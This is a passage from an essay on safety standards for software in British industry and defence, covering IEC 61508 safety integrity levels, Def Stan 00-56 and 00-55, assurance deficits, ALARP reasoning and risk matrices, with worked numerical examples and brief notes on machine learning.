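For hardware, the engineers can check this. Suppose the sensor, controller and dump valve together develop a hidden dangerous fault once in 50 years, and the operator tests them every year. A fault goes undetected for six months on average, so the function is unavailable for a fraction 0.02 × 0.5 = 0.01 of the time, which is twice the limit. Testing every six months would halve that fraction to 0.005, which is equal to the limit.

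Alternatively, the company could install a duplicate set and keep the yearly test. If the two sets failed independently, both would be out of action at once for about 0.0001 of the time. If one fault in ten disables both, shared faults add another 0.001, so the total is about 0.0011, or 1 in 900. This comfortably meets the target, and shared faults account for nine-tenths of the remaining time out of action.

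The drafters were wary of what Brazendale called "the numbers game", so they limited these calculations. Under the 1995 draft, nobody could claim that a single programmable system would fail less often than once in 100,000 demands. At SIL 2, a component whose failure modes are hard to predict, such as a microprocessor, needed either good self-diagnosis or a system design that could tolerate its failure.

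Software contributes no number to the calculation. Instead the standard grades development methods as recommended (R) or highly recommended (HR) at each SIL. Brazendale printed an extract from the draft:

| Method | SIL 1 | SIL 2 | SIL 3 | SIL 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Formal methods (mathematical specification and proof) | – | R | R | HR |
| Semi-formal methods | R | HR | HR | HR |
| Structured design methodology | HR | HR | HR | HR |
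| Modular design | HR | HR | HR | HR |
| Design and coding standards | R | HR | HR | HR |

Developers may use a technique that isn't in the tables if they justify it. Ladkin counts almost 60 documents that they must produce under the 2010 edition, about a third of them on testing.

Assessors then examine the record. The 61508 Association's *CASS TOEs for Software Assessment in Relation to IEC 61508-3:2010 (Edition 2)* (2023) gives them an informal scale of rigour taken from the standard. The lowest grade covers work with few or no objective acceptance criteria, such as black-box testing based on judgement. The middle grade needs objective criteria, such as a measure of how much code the tests reached, and the highest needs systematic reasoning, such as a formal proof. SIL 1 and SIL 2 call for only the lowest grade, SIL 3 for the middle one where it is available, and SIL 4 for the highest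 available. The assessor's independence also rises, from a separate person at SIL 1 to a separate organisation at SIL 4.

For the pressure vessel, the hardware engineer has to show a probability of failure below 1 in 200, while the programmer has to show that the team used suitable methods. Suppose the program has a fault that defeats the shutdown on 1 in 50 demands. Duplicating the equipment doesn't help, because both sets run the same program. The function now fails on about 2.1% of demands and the risk is four times the target, but the hardware calculation would still give a failure probability of 1 in 900.

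### Whether rigour is a good substitute

Moving from SIL 2 to SIL 3 is supposed to make dangerous failures ten times rarer, but nobody has shown that the additional methods have that effect on software. As in Hughes's objection, a company knows what a formal proof costs but not how much risk it removes.

The tables' entries also vary in scope. Ladkin (2010) points out in *Software-Richtlinien für IEC 61508* that "formal methods" covers hundreds of techniques for specifying, analysing and testing programs, while "reliability block diagrams" names just one. Two teams could both satisfy the formal methods entry after doing quite different amounts of work.

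For software, IEC 61508 deliberately grades confidence in how a component was developed rather than its reliability. It calls this "systematic capability", which Ladkin stresses isn't a probability. The forthcoming edition separates systematic capability more clearly from the SIL required for the hazard. This corrects a common misunderstanding, but the operator still has no figure for the risk.

Brazendale defended the approach by arguing that nobody can test a complex program completely, so developers should control the rigour of quality assurance, the choice of techniques and the structure of the software, all of which influence its quality. An agreed list also makes assessments more consistent. The 61508 Association wrote its guide partly to make verdicts depend less on one assessor's preferences. A company that had to devise its own case for every controller, as Nuclear Electric did at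 Sizewell B, would spend far more and might not get a better result.

HSE's accident data support part of this defence. If most failures begin in specifications and later changes, it makes sense to require hazard analysis, careful specification and control of changes. But those are worthwhile at every SIL. The grading assumes that projects using more of the recommended techniques have fewer accidents, and the data don't show whether this is true. It seems reasonable to require rigour as a minimum standard, but rigour seems a weak basis for claiming a tenfold improvement.

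At the lower safety integrity levels, companies could also do more to measure how often a program fails. Showing that it fails on no more than 1 in 200 demands takes about 600 demands without a failure, and a test rig that simulates rising pressure could run them in days. Testing has limits, but it would provide direct evidence about the finished program, which the development record can't.

Another response is to make long-term safety depend less on the initial failure rate. Bishop (2016), in *Software Safety Requirements according to IEC 61508*, argues that initial reliability has little effect on long-term safety if the program has few dangerous faults, engineers usually fix them once they cause a failure, and a fallback normally prevents an accident. Suppose a program has five such faults, and engineers successfully repair the fault after nine in ten failures. The program should then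 fail at most 5 / 0.9 ≈ 5.6 times on average over its life, however often the triggering conditions arise. If the fallback fails once in 100 times, the program should cause at most about 0.056 accidents on average over its life.

This argument is appealing because it doesn't require predicting how people will use the system. However, it relies on an estimate of how many faults remain, and on somebody noticing each failure, finding the cause and correcting every copy. A fleet of identical controllers that share their records fits these conditions better than a one-off system. The argument offers little reassurance where no fallback exists, because the first failure may cause an accident.

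### Older plant and the limits of compliance

Most British process plants predate IEC 61508. According to the 61508 Association, their operators don't have to replace a safety system merely because the standard has appeared, but they should be able to show that the system is adequate in light of it. Producing all the missing documents would cost a great deal for little reduction in risk, and would take scarce experts away from more useful work.

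HSE similarly accepts that what is reasonable for a new plant may not be reasonable for an old one. It suggests that operators identify their most critical safety functions, compare at least a sample of them with IEC 61511, and then decide whether to do more. Operators can make worthwhile partial improvements without rebuilding anything, because about half of IEC 61511 concerns management, including maintenance, testing and control of changes. They also have to repeat the comparison, because new technology may make a higher standard reasonably practicable.

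Full compliance with IEC 61508 does not prove in law that a risk is ALARP, because a court makes the final decision. Following good practice spares a company from weighing risk against cost, but HSE (2025) notes that the legal duty to do so remains. The company must also show that the practice is relevant and up to date. HSE took part in the meetings that produced the 61508 Association's software guide, yet the guide warns that inspectors need not accept such an assessment as sufficient evidence of safety.

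For example, the 2010 edition of IEC 61508 requires companies to identify hazards from foreseeable malicious acts, but only recommends that they analyse the security threats and specify security requirements. Ladkin notes that it never explicitly requires them to fix what they find. A company could therefore comply with those clauses and leave a known weakness unfixed, even though the 1974 Act would still require it to take reasonable precautions.

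The 61508 Association's *ALARP Framework* (2019) observes that engineers often design a plant first and then determine which SILs will make it safe enough, and it questions whether this approach is itself ALARP. By the time they determine the SILs, it may be too late to choose a less hazardous process or a stronger vessel. In the example above, a vessel that could withstand the highest possible pressure might not need the safety function, but a SIL calculation would not have revealed that option.

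### Artificial intelligence

The 2010 edition barely mentions artificial intelligence (AI). A table of software design techniques lists AI as a means of correcting faults. The table is neutral on this use at SIL 1, as *AI at work* (2021) notes, and marks it "not recommended" at higher levels. *Functional Safety and Artificial Intelligence*, a blog post by the chip maker Analog Devices, interprets this as advice against any use of AI above SIL 1.

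The entry concerns the narrower case of programs that reconfigure a system after a fault. Another clause, quoted in *On Safety Assessment of Artificial Intelligence* (2020), describes AI as an efficient aid to predicting and correcting faults, because its rules might come directly from the specification and engineers could check them against it. This description fits the expert systems of the 1990s, but a neural network derives its behaviour from examples, so there may be no written rules to check.

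*Safety design concepts for statistical machine learning components* (2020) argues that machine learning can't directly meet IEC 61508's requirements, because the developer infers the program from a finite set of data and expects it to be wrong some of the time. For the same reason, the methods the standard recommends are much less useful for machine learning. A team can follow modular design strictly when writing the code that runs a neural network and still learn almost nothing about which images the network will misread.

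A third edition of IEC 61508 is close to publication. Voting on the final text of Part 1, the general requirements, closed on 13 November 2026, as did voting on the software part (IEC, 2026). Neither part had been published by early December. The 61508 Association's *Standards Development* gives early 2027 as the expected publication date. The new Part 1 clarifies how its scope applies to AI but mostly refers readers to guidance elsewhere.

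It does this by sorting AI into technology classes, an idea from ISO/IEC TR 5469, a technical report on functional safety and AI (ISO/IEC, 2024). Engineers can develop and review class I technology under existing safety standards. Class II technology doesn't fully fit those standards, but known methods can fill the gap. For class III, no adequate set of methods is known. A draft of Part 1 issued by BSI, the British standards body, covers class I directly, but covers class II only with additional requirements from ISO/IEC TS 22440, the successor to TR 5469.

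That successor is unfinished and will have separate parts for requirements, guidance and examples. The comment period on a committee draft of the examples closed on 11 April 2026, according to ISO/IEC. Like the earlier report, it covers AI inside a safety function, conventional safety functions that guard an AI system, and AI tools that help engineers build safety functions. The second use is the easiest to reconcile with IEC 61508, because engineers can assign a SIL to the conventional function, such as a shutdown, and assume little about the AI. Carmakers have a separate document, ISO/PAS 8800.

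Ladkin (2024), in *Functional Safety and Oracular Subsystems*, considers it an open question how to verify a machine-learning component inside the safety function. Adler and Klaes (2022), in *Assurance Cases as Foundation Stone for Auditing AI-enabled and Autonomous Systems*, doubt that a table of methods graded by SIL can be adapted to such components. They propose that developers argue the safety of each system from its own evidence in an assurance case, which is another name for a safety case.

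## Def Stan 00-56 and the shift from failure rates to confidence in evidence

Britain's Ministry of Defence (MoD) had already moved from prescribed methods to safety cases in 2004. During the 1990s, its standards prescribed techniques for writing safety-critical software, though nobody could link those techniques to a failure rate. Under the new approach, contractors could choose their own methods but had to argue from evidence that the finished system was safe. They and the officials who bought from them had to decide how much evidence was enough.

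The Ministry of Defence (MoD) accepts the same duty as other employers. Its *Safety Management Requirements for Defence Systems* (2023), the current Def Stan 00-56, states that MoD policy is to make every identified risk to life ALARP and tolerable. Contractors supply the evidence, but only the named person accountable for the activity can judge whether the risk is ALARP.

### From prescribed methods to arguments

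The MoD issued interim versions of two standards on 5 April 1991. Def Stan 00-56 covered hazard analysis and the safety classification of computer systems, and Def Stan 00-55 covered the procurement of safety-critical software. For safety-critical functions, 00-55 required formal methods, which the draft of IEC 61508 highly recommended only at SIL 4. *The Evolution of Def Stan 00-55 and 00-56* says that a 1989 draft caused controversy and that 00-55 in particular became a forum for a wider British dispute about formal methods.

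The Ministry of Defence replaced the interim 00-56 with a full edition, *Safety Management Requirements for Defence Systems*, in 1996, and the interim 00-55 with a full edition, *Requirements for Safety Related Software in Defence Equipment*, in 1997. The catalogue publisher GlobalSpec describes the 1997 edition as covering all safety-related software in defence equipment but not the safety of the whole system. This boundary was awkward because HSE's accident data suggested that many failures begin in the specification, where programmers depend on what the system's designers tell them.

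Issue 3 of 00-56, dated 17 December 2004, dropped the mandatory processes. Hamilton's *A New Concept in Defence Safety Standards* explains that suppliers instead had to justify their systems with explicit arguments based on compelling evidence. This gave them more flexibility, especially with commercial products not developed to a military standard. Issue 4, which the Ministry of Defence published in June 2007, clarified the text and removed its interim label. It required stronger arguments for more dangerous systems. It also called for people to keep challenging the safety case throughout the system's life by looking for "counter-evidence" that might undermine an accepted argument.

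The MoD declared 00-55 obsolete on 29 April 2005. According to Jolliffe's *Re-Issuing Def Stan 00-55* (2014), people expected 00-56 to provide guidance on developing and buying safety-related software, but that guidance "proved elusive".

### Grading a gap in the evidence

The most detailed attempt came from the Software Systems Engineering Initiative at the University of York, which completed a Standard of Best Practice (SoBP) for the MoD in August 2009. Menon, Hawkins and colleagues write in *An Overview of the SoBP for Software* that the lack of guidance affected many projects, including the Chinook Mark 3 helicopter, where officials had difficulty determining whether the software was safe.

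Under their method, a software safety case must show that the safety requirements are complete and accurate, and that the software meets them. Assessors must be able to trace each requirement up to a hazard and down to the code. The software must also have basic qualities, such as freedom from divide-by-zero errors and proper version control, because otherwise nobody could trust the rest of the evidence.

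Nobody can know everything relevant to these claims, so every safety case has gaps. Menon and colleagues use the term "assurance deficit" for a gap that lowers justified confidence in a claim. The team has to identify each deficit and either close it or explain why it is acceptable.

Suppose the Navy wants to fit its patrol boats with a commercial display that shows the depth of water under the keel, and the supplier doesn't include the source code. The team writing the safety argument wants to claim that the display never shows a wrong depth without a warning. Without the code, nobody can analyse the paths that the tests didn't reach, so the claim rests on testing and the supplier's record. The team looks for deficits like this at each step of writing the argument, because every choice of claim, assumption or evidence leaves something out.

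Next, the team considers how much the safety argument depends on this claim. It depends heavily on the claim if the display is the crew's only source of depth information, and less if a separate alarm warns of shallow water. If the project has already set a safety integrity requirement for the component, the team can use it as a guide.

The team then judges how much the missing information would add to confidence in the claim. Source code would add a lot if the tests covered only ordinary conditions, but much less if the program were small enough for a test rig to have tried nearly every input.

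Together, these two judgements determine the impact of the deficit, which the team places in one of three classes modelled on HSE's regions of risk. An intolerable deficit has too great an impact for anyone to justify it, whatever the cost of closing it. A broadly acceptable deficit has a negligible impact and needs no more work. A tolerable deficit is acceptable only if closing it would cost too much for the impact it has. The same missing code could fall into any of the three:

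| Use of the display | Importance of the claim | What the source code would add | Likely class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crew's only source of depth | High | A lot | Intolerable |
| Crew also has a separate shallow-water alarm | Medium | A lot | Tolerable |
| Records depths for later surveys, not for navigation | Very low | A lot | Broadly acceptable |

For a boat fitted with the alarm, buying access to the code and analysing it would cost £200,000, while extra tests with faulty sensor signals would cost £20,000. If the tests would resolve most of the doubt, the team can run them and argue that access to the code isn't worth buying. Menon and colleagues accept that a team could do a formal cost-benefit analysis here, but they expect qualitative reasoning to be more useful in many cases. Either way, the team has to write down its justification.

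If the team can't justify a deficit and has no prospect of doing so, managers have to intervene, and they can add assurance work, repeat earlier steps, reduce the risk elsewhere in the system or end the development. If a display is the only source of depth information, fitting an alarm would make the claim less important, which might move the deficit from intolerable to tolerable without anyone seeing the code.

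Assessors can also use a deficit to decide where to look for counter-evidence, because the missing information might contradict the claim. If a similar display on another ship once froze while showing an old depth, the gap should get a higher rating. Menon and colleagues want assessors to ask for evidence that the developers searched for counter-evidence, so a safety case that contains only favourable results isn't enough.

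This method fits the purpose of a safety case better than the tables in IEC 61508 because it is based on what a particular piece of evidence would add for a particular system. Menon and colleagues deny that any standard argument is sufficient in every case. But both ratings are judgements, with no fixed boundary between the classes, so a contractor facing a £200,000 bill has an incentive to decide that the missing code would add little.

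### What confidence is worth

Menon and colleagues suggest that their method makes the claim about a system's risk "as confident as reasonably practicable" (ACARP). The Sizewell B study group had left it to negotiation how much an operator must spend on showing that software is reliable. ACARP offers an answer, which is that the operator keeps gathering evidence until the cost is out of proportion to the impact of the remaining gaps.

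ACARP's weakness is that more confidence doesn't make a system safer, as the study group had already noticed. *Interpreting ALARP* (Menon, Bloomfield and Clement, 2013) makes the same point. Evidence reduces risk only by changing a decision, and this gives a way to estimate its value.

Suppose tests can't resolve the doubt about the display, and the engineers see a 1 in 10 chance of a serious fault in the code. Groundings would cause 0.01 deaths a year across the fleet with the fault and 0.0001 without it. A second, independent display on every boat would cost £1 million in total and remove 90% of the risk for 20 years. The value of a life is again £2 million, with a disproportion factor of 10.

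Before any analysis, the expected risk is

(0.1 × 0.01) + (0.9 × 0.0001) = 0.00109 deaths a year

The second displays would prevent about 0.0196 deaths in 20 years, which justifies spending up to about £392,000. The Navy therefore doesn't have to buy them. If the Navy knew the fault existed, the displays would prevent 0.18 deaths and the limit would be £3.6 million, so it would have to buy them.

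Suppose an analysis of the source code would settle the question, and the supplier won't repair any fault it reveals. The analysis would have a one in ten chance of leading the Navy to buy the displays. On average, the analysis would prevent 0.018 deaths, worth £360,000 under the same rule, and add £100,000 to the bill for displays. The Navy should therefore be willing to pay up to £260,000 for the analysis, so the £200,000 price is reasonable.

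If the second displays cost only £30,000, the analysis would be a waste of money. Even without the fault, the displays would justify spending up to £36,000, so the Navy would have to buy them whatever the analysis found.

This calculation uses the expected risk, but Menon, Bloomfield and Clement report no consensus on whether to use that or the worst case. The choice changes the outcome here. If the Navy has to assume the worst case of 0.01 deaths a year, it must buy the £1 million displays immediately unless it can show that the code is sound. This gives it a strong financial reason to pay for the analysis, since a good result would save it £1 million. Assuming the worst case puts the cost of uncertainty on the party that can reduce it, but somebody has to set a credible upper limit on the risk.

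### When separate ALARP claims don't add up

Menon, Bloomfield and Clement also examined real safety cases from several industries. A common argument was that a system's risk was ALARP because its designers had reduced the risk from each hazard to ALARP. The cases typically did not justify this inference, which can be wrong even when the claim about each hazard is correct.

A single measure can reduce the risk from several hazards. Suppose five suppliers each write part of the software for a warship. A £300,000 code-analysis tool would prevent 0.004 deaths from each part over the ship's life, and all five suppliers could share one copy.

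| Who makes the decision | Deaths prevented | Value at £2 million each | Limit at a factor of 10 | Must they spend £300,000? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One supplier, for its own part | 0.004 | £8,000 | £80,000 | No |
| One body, for all five parts | 0.02 | £40,000 | £400,000 | Yes |

Each supplier can correctly claim that buying the tool would be grossly disproportionate. But the ship's risk isn't ALARP, because the tool is reasonably practicable for the ship as a whole.

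A measure that reduces one risk can also increase another. Menon, Bloomfield and Clement note that a precaution against fire on a submarine may increase the risk of drowning, and that more realistic training makes operations safer but training more dangerous. For example, night exercises might cause an extra 0.1 deaths a year in training and prevent 0.3 on operations. An official responsible only for training could reduce training deaths by cancelling the exercises, but total deaths would rise by 0.2 a year.

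Several suppliers may also rely on the same limited resource. For example, three suppliers may each assume that the operator will respond to their alarm. Each argument may hold when only one alarm sounds, but if all three sound at once, the operator may be unable to deal with any of them properly.

The paper avoids these errors by applying the test to complete designs. Its formula can be rearranged as follows. A design with risk *R* and cost *C* is ALARP if no alternative has a lower risk *R*′ and either costs less or satisfies

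(*R* − *R*′) / (*C*′ − *C*) > *k*

where *C*′ is the alternative's cost and *k* is the smallest reduction in risk per pound that the operator must still pay for. With the figures used here, *k* is one death per £20 million. The shared tool prevents one death per £15 million, so the ship needs it. For one supplier alone, it prevents only one per £75 million.

This requires someone who knows the whole system and has authority over it. Military buyers often ask each supplier for a separate ALARP claim, and the suppliers may not know about each other. The current Def Stan 00-56 addresses part of the problem. It recommends a single safety case where possible and makes contractors record what they assume about neighbouring systems. It also reserves the ALARP judgement for the accountable person, who is better placed than any supplier to notice a shared measure if the suppliers' documents reveal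 it.

### The return of Def Stan 00-55

The Standard of Best Practice didn't solve the MoD's problem with software. Jolliffe reports that by 2014, after several attempts to provide guidance for suppliers, the obsolete 00-55 was still one of the most frequently downloaded defence standards. The MoD also wanted clarity and consistency when it bought software, so it decided to reissue 00-55. The downloads suggest that engineers wanted more specific instructions than 00-56 gave them, though they don't show that the old methods worked.

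The new edition appeared in December 2014 and covered "programmable elements". According to a seminar notice in *SCSC Event* (Parsons, 2014), the new name reflected the aim of covering technologies such as chips that engineers can reprogram after manufacture. According to *Defence Standards 00-56, 00-55 and 00-27* (DE&S, 2015), a bulletin from the MoD's procurement arm, the MoD set five objectives and let contractors meet them through published civil standards. It did not go back to writing its own list of methods. Contractors had to define the software's safety requirements, preserve them as the design became more detailed, and show that the software met them. They also had to find unintended behaviour and mitigate its effects. The fifth objective was to match the confidence in all this work to the software's contribution to risk, which kept the central idea of the goal-based approach.

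GlobalSpec lists a July 2021 edition as the latest. Issue 5, which the Ministry of Defence's *Defence Code of Practice (DCOP) 109 Software and Programmable Hardware* (2026) treats as current, adds a sixth objective that requires contractors to address the safety consequences of software that adapts its behaviour. The code of practice covers ordnance, munitions and explosives. It puts IEC 61508 first among three civil standards that the MoD has already approved for use with 00-55; the other two come from aviation.

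Under 00-56, the safety management requirements of any alternative standard, including IEC 61508, must be equivalent to those of the Ministry of Defence (MoD) and produce equivalent evidence. The contractor must write extra safety requirements to cover any shortfall. Part 2 of 00-56, the guidance volume, has an annex on adopting IEC 61508, and 00-55 has its own adoption instructions. A contractor that follows the 00-55 instructions doesn't need to reassess whether IEC 61508 is suitable, because the committee responsible for 00-55 has already done so. A contractor that proposes a standard not on the list needs an independent evaluation of that choice. Independent experts must evaluate the software itself whichever standard the contractor uses.

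According to the 2026 code, the requirements that projects most often overlook are to agree on a civil standard and on the extent and depth of the evidence before signing the contract. Projects that skip the agreement on evidence can't show that they comply, and what the contractor delivers is likely to be poor or missing. Under a goal-based standard, the buyer has to decide early what it will accept as proof, but some MoD projects still fail to do this more than 20 years after the change.

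For software, the goal-based approach has largely led back to standards that prescribe methods. According to the code, a rigorous development process is the only viable way to mitigate hazards from bugs in munitions, and the level of rigour depends on how severe the consequences of a failure would be. The doubts about whether such standards work therefore apply to the MoD's approach too. *Planning the Unplanned Experiment*, the proceedings of a 2014 workshop, likens relying on them to running an experiment that is unlikely to give a clear result unless somebody collects suitable data.

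### What the current standard asks for

The Ministry of Defence (MoD) published the current edition of 00-56 Part 1, Issue 8, in October 2023. Its main change was to replace every "should" in the requirements with "shall", so that contractors could not treat them as optional unless the MoD agreed. The parent safety policy, the MoD's *JSP 815 Defence Safety Management System Guidance Framework* (2026), has a more recent revision, dated 1 September 2026. BSI's *BS EN IEC 63187-1 Systems engineering* (2025), a draft standard on system safety for complex defence programmes, may become an international counterpart to 00-56.

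Under clause 9.7.13 of Issue 8, contractors are to use qualitative estimates when it isn't practicable to quantify how likely a failure is. Clause 9.8.2 extends this to the severity and likelihood of accidents, but the contractor must justify the estimate, obtain the MoD's agreement and assess a reasonable worst case. The contractor must also record its data, assumptions and judgements so that others can reconstruct the result.

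The worst-case rule partly settles the question that Menon, Bloomfield and Clement left open. For the patrol boats, it would push the Navy towards planning for 0.01 deaths a year rather than 0.00109. The contractor and the MoD would still have to agree on what counts as reasonable, which is easier for a 1 in 10 chance of a fault than for a failure nobody has imagined.

Contractors must also use engineering methods that can detect counter-evidence, and their safety plan must name the most effective ways to confirm or refute that the system meets its requirements. This is a useful test of a proposed method, because a review that would approve the design whether or not it was safe adds nothing to the safety case. Counter-evidence may also come from accidents, incidents or changes in the system's surroundings. Issue 8 treats counter-evidence that first emerges in service as a possible sign that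 the earlier engineering work wasn't good enough.

A contractor may deliver a system with gaps in its evidence, but it must give a rationale for operating the system and describe how to mitigate the remaining risk. If it can't provide a rationale, it must raise the matter with the MoD.

### Machine learning and autonomous systems

Issue 8 deals with machine learning mainly in notes to its general requirements. Contractors normally have to trace each safety requirement from the hazard that prompted it to the part of the software that implements it. According to the notes, this may be impossible with machine learning, in which case contractors must preserve the intent of the requirement, document their approach and provide another argument that the software satisfies it. Otherwise, the hazard log would list controls that nobody could show to be present.

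This concession is sensible, but it removes one of the four supports of a safety case under the 2009 method. Suppose a drone must not fly within 50 metres of people. In conventional software, a reviewer could find the code that enforces the distance. With a learned controller, the team might have to rely on test flights and simulations, which are again limited in what they can prove. A separate conventional program that overrides the controller within 50 metres would restore part of the trace, although it would still depend on detecting the people.

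Another note concerns autonomous systems, which may behave unexpectedly because of how they are designed. Contractors must analyse any unexpected behaviour to decide whether it is part of the design or counterevidence of an unsafe system. It could be both. For example, a drone's training might lead it to take an unfamiliar route that passes too close to a crowd. Elsewhere, Issue 8 requires contractors to consider the harmful effects of normal functions, so they can't dismiss the behaviour just because the drone worked as designed.

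Autonomous systems can also pass uncertainty to other equipment. An AI sensor might report a 70% probability that an object is a vehicle, and a second system has to act on that figure. Issue 8 therefore places more weight on the command summary, a document that sets out the assumptions and limitations for using the system safely. It also warns that rapidly advancing technologies may fail in new ways and need closer monitoring and more frequent analysis.

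The Ministry of Defence (MoD) sets out its broader AI policy in *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024), known as JSP 936. A 2025 MoD report calls Part 1 the principal policy framework for adopting AI safely and responsibly. According to AGORA's *JSP 936 V1.1 Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence*, it applies five principles to the MoD's development and use of AI: human centricity, responsibility, understanding, bias and harm mitigation, and reliability. It also covers governance, safety, security and assurance throughout a system's life, and its scope includes robotic and autonomous systems. Part 2, a toolkit for assessing ethical risks, is unavailable to the general public, according to *JSP 936*, a page of supporting resources for military AI projects.

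## Risk matrices when failure probabilities are unknown

Def Stan 00-56 lets contractors estimate likelihood in words when they can't calculate it. Defence engineers often turn those words into a decision with a risk matrix, a table that combines a severity category and a likelihood category into a risk class. The class determines how senior a person must be to accept the risk. The matrix doesn't require a failure rate for the software, but someone still has to choose a likelihood category, and that choice can determine the risk class.

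### A British defence matrix

The UK Ministry of Defence's *JSP 520 Part 2, Vol 8* (2015) gives an example risk matrix for ordnance, munitions and explosives. The ministry calls it purely illustrative, and each project has to adapt it and justify the result. The matrix's yearly rates are per individual and per system.

| Likelihood | Meaning, over the system's life | Yearly rate | Catastrophic | Critical | Marginal | Negligible |
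|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent | Happens continually | Above 1 in 1,000 | A | A | A | B |
| Probable | Likely to happen often | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000 | A | A | B | C |
| Occasional | Likely to happen several times | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100,000 | A | B | C | C |
| Remote | Likely to happen at some time | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 1 million | B | C | C | D |
| Improbable | Unlikely, but could happen exceptionally | 1 in 1 million to 1 in 10 million | C | C | D | D |
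| Incredible | Extremely unlikely | Below 1 in 10 million | C | D | D | D |

For people directly involved, such as crew and maintainers, "catastrophic" means several deaths and "critical" means one death or several severe injuries. "Marginal" means one severe injury or several minor ones, and "negligible" means at most one minor injury. The scale is one step stricter for everyone else, so the death of one passer-by is catastrophic.

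Class A risks are intolerable. Only an officer or official at two-star level, equivalent to a major-general, may accept one, in writing and for exceptional reasons. Class B risks are undesirable, and the project team leader may accept them through the project's safety panel if further reduction is impracticable. The panel can accept class C risks that are ALARP. It can also accept class D risks, which are broadly acceptable, but must keep monitoring them. DE&S's *ALARP in a Military Equipment Capability Context* (2013) matches a similar set of classes to HSE's three regions, with B and C as the tolerable region.

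### One software hazard, from description to sign-off

Suppose the Army is buying a vehicle that launches rockets. A program controls the firing circuit, and a crew of three reloads the launcher by hand. One hazard in the project's hazard log is that the program sends a firing signal while the crew is reloading. Before reloading, the crew should remove a key, which breaks the circuit, so an accident requires both a false signal and a forgotten key.

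The team rates severity by the worst credible outcome. A rocket that fires during reloading could kill the whole crew, so the hazard is catastrophic.

The team could use judgement to assign the likelihood. If the engineers know of no false signals on similar launchers and trust the supplier's development process, they might call the accident "improbable". That puts it in class C, which the safety panel can accept. Another team with the same evidence might choose "remote", which puts it in class B, and the team leader would have to accept it.

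If information is missing or inadequate, JSP 520 requires the team to assume the worst. Taken literally, this means rating the probability "frequent", so the hazard becomes class A and goes to a two-star officer. The current Def Stan 00-56 calls for a reasonable worst case instead, which is more open to argument.

The team could also treat the software fault as a certainty and calculate how often the other safeguards fail. Suppose the crew reloads 100 times a year, the program sends a false signal every time, and the crew forgets the key once in 1,000 reloads. The accident would then happen once in ten years, far inside class A. Now suppose the designers add a switch that cuts the circuit whenever the loading hatch is open, and the switch sticks once in 20,000 reloads. If the two safeguards fail independently, the rate becomes

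100 × 0.001 × 0.00005 = 0.000005 accidents a year

This rate is "remote", which makes the risk class B. Testing can then justify a little credit for the program. Thirty realistic simulated reloads without a false signal are enough to claim, with 95% confidence, that the program sends one on at most a tenth of reloads. That lowers the rate to 0.0000005 a year, which is "improbable" and makes the risk class C. More testing can't improve the class, because this matrix puts no catastrophic risk below C.

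Treating the fault as certain seems the most useful approach here. The calculation relies mainly on the measurable failure rates of a switch and a crew. It also showed that the switch was needed, which a team that judged the accident improbable might never have considered.

Whichever method it uses, the team records the category and its evidence in the hazard log and explains why no further measure is reasonably practicable. An independent panel reviews the safety evidence for munitions. The project's own safety panel can then accept the class C risk.

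### The American alternative

The US Department of Defense's *MIL-STD-882E* (2012) has a similar matrix for hazards in general but treats software separately. The standard states that the probability of a single software function failing is difficult to determine at best and cannot be based on historical data. Engineers instead combine severity with the software's degree of control over dangerous equipment to get a criticality index from 1 (most critical) to 5.

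| Control category | Role of the software | Catastrophic | Critical | Marginal | Negligible |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Autonomous | Controls the equipment, and nothing else can intervene in time | 1 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| 2. Semi-autonomous | Controls the equipment but leaves time for independent safety mechanisms, or displays a warning that an operator must act on at once | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| 3. Redundant fault tolerant | Issues commands that someone or something else must complete, or informs critical decisions, with several independent safeguards | 2 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
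| 4. Influential | Informs an operator who need not act to avoid an accident | 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 5. No safety impact | Neither controls the equipment nor supplies safety information | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

The index sets the minimum safety work. Software at 5 needs none. At 4, the developers carry out tests aimed specifically at safety. At 3, they test in depth and also analyse the requirements and architecture. They add an analysis of the detailed design at 2 and of the code at 1.

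If the launcher had neither a key nor a switch, its program would be autonomous. The hazard is catastrophic, so the index would be 1. With the key alone, the program might count as semi-autonomous, but the index would still be 1. With both the key and the switch, and a crew member who has to complete every firing command, the program could qualify for category 3. The index would then be 2, and the developers could leave out the code analysis.

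If the developers don't finish the required work, the project must record a high risk for index 1, serious for 2, medium for 3 and low for 4. For the launcher with only a key, the programme manager must either pay for the missing analysis or prepare a formal request for someone to accept a high risk. Missing evidence therefore counts against the system, as it does under the British worst-case rule, but the manager also knows exactly which work would remove the penalty.

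The engineers then assess the defects they found, because finishing the work doesn't make the software safe. Suppose they find through code analysis that the program sends a firing signal whenever it restarts. Under the standard's optional guidance, they assume that the defect will occur and count the independent safeguards left to prevent a catastrophic or critical accident. The risk is high with no safeguards left, serious with one, medium with two and low with three. The launcher's risk would be serious if the key were the only safeguard and medium if there were also the hatch switch.

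Counting safeguards is easier than estimating their failure rates, but it treats them all as equally good. Two manual checks that each fail one time in 100 would together fail one time in 10,000, and the risk would be rated medium. The hatch switch alone fails half as often as the two checks together, yet the risk from a launcher that relied only on the switch would be rated serious.

The main strength of the American method is that engineers can tell from the design how much control the software has. Two assessors should find it easier to agree on whether anything can override a program than on how often the program will fail. But as with IEC 61508, nobody has shown how much risk each additional analysis removes.

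British projects can't adopt the American standard unchanged. It requires the lowest acceptable risk within the constraints of cost, schedule and performance, which is not a test of gross disproportion. If contractors use the standard, the Ministry of Defence requires them to rework its matrix so that officials can judge whether a risk to life is ALARP and tolerable. Contractors must also add a structured safety argument, because the American process produces evidence but no safety case.

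A speaker at a 2023 conference of the American defence-industry association NDIA noted that the standard had no guidance on machine learning and was under revision. *Adapted Risk Assessment for Safety Certification of AI-Enabled Mission Software Applications* (Mutuel, 2024) presents the US Army aviation safety office's work on the problem. Engineers can still establish how much control a learned component has, but the required code analysis and the methods that IEC 61508 recommends are less useful for such a component.

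### How a matrix can rank risks wrongly

The best-known criticism of risk matrices is *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?*, a 2008 paper by the risk analyst Tony Cox. He showed that a typical matrix can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction of randomly chosen pairs of hazards, in some cases fewer than one in ten. It can give very different risks the same rating and rate a smaller risk above a larger one.

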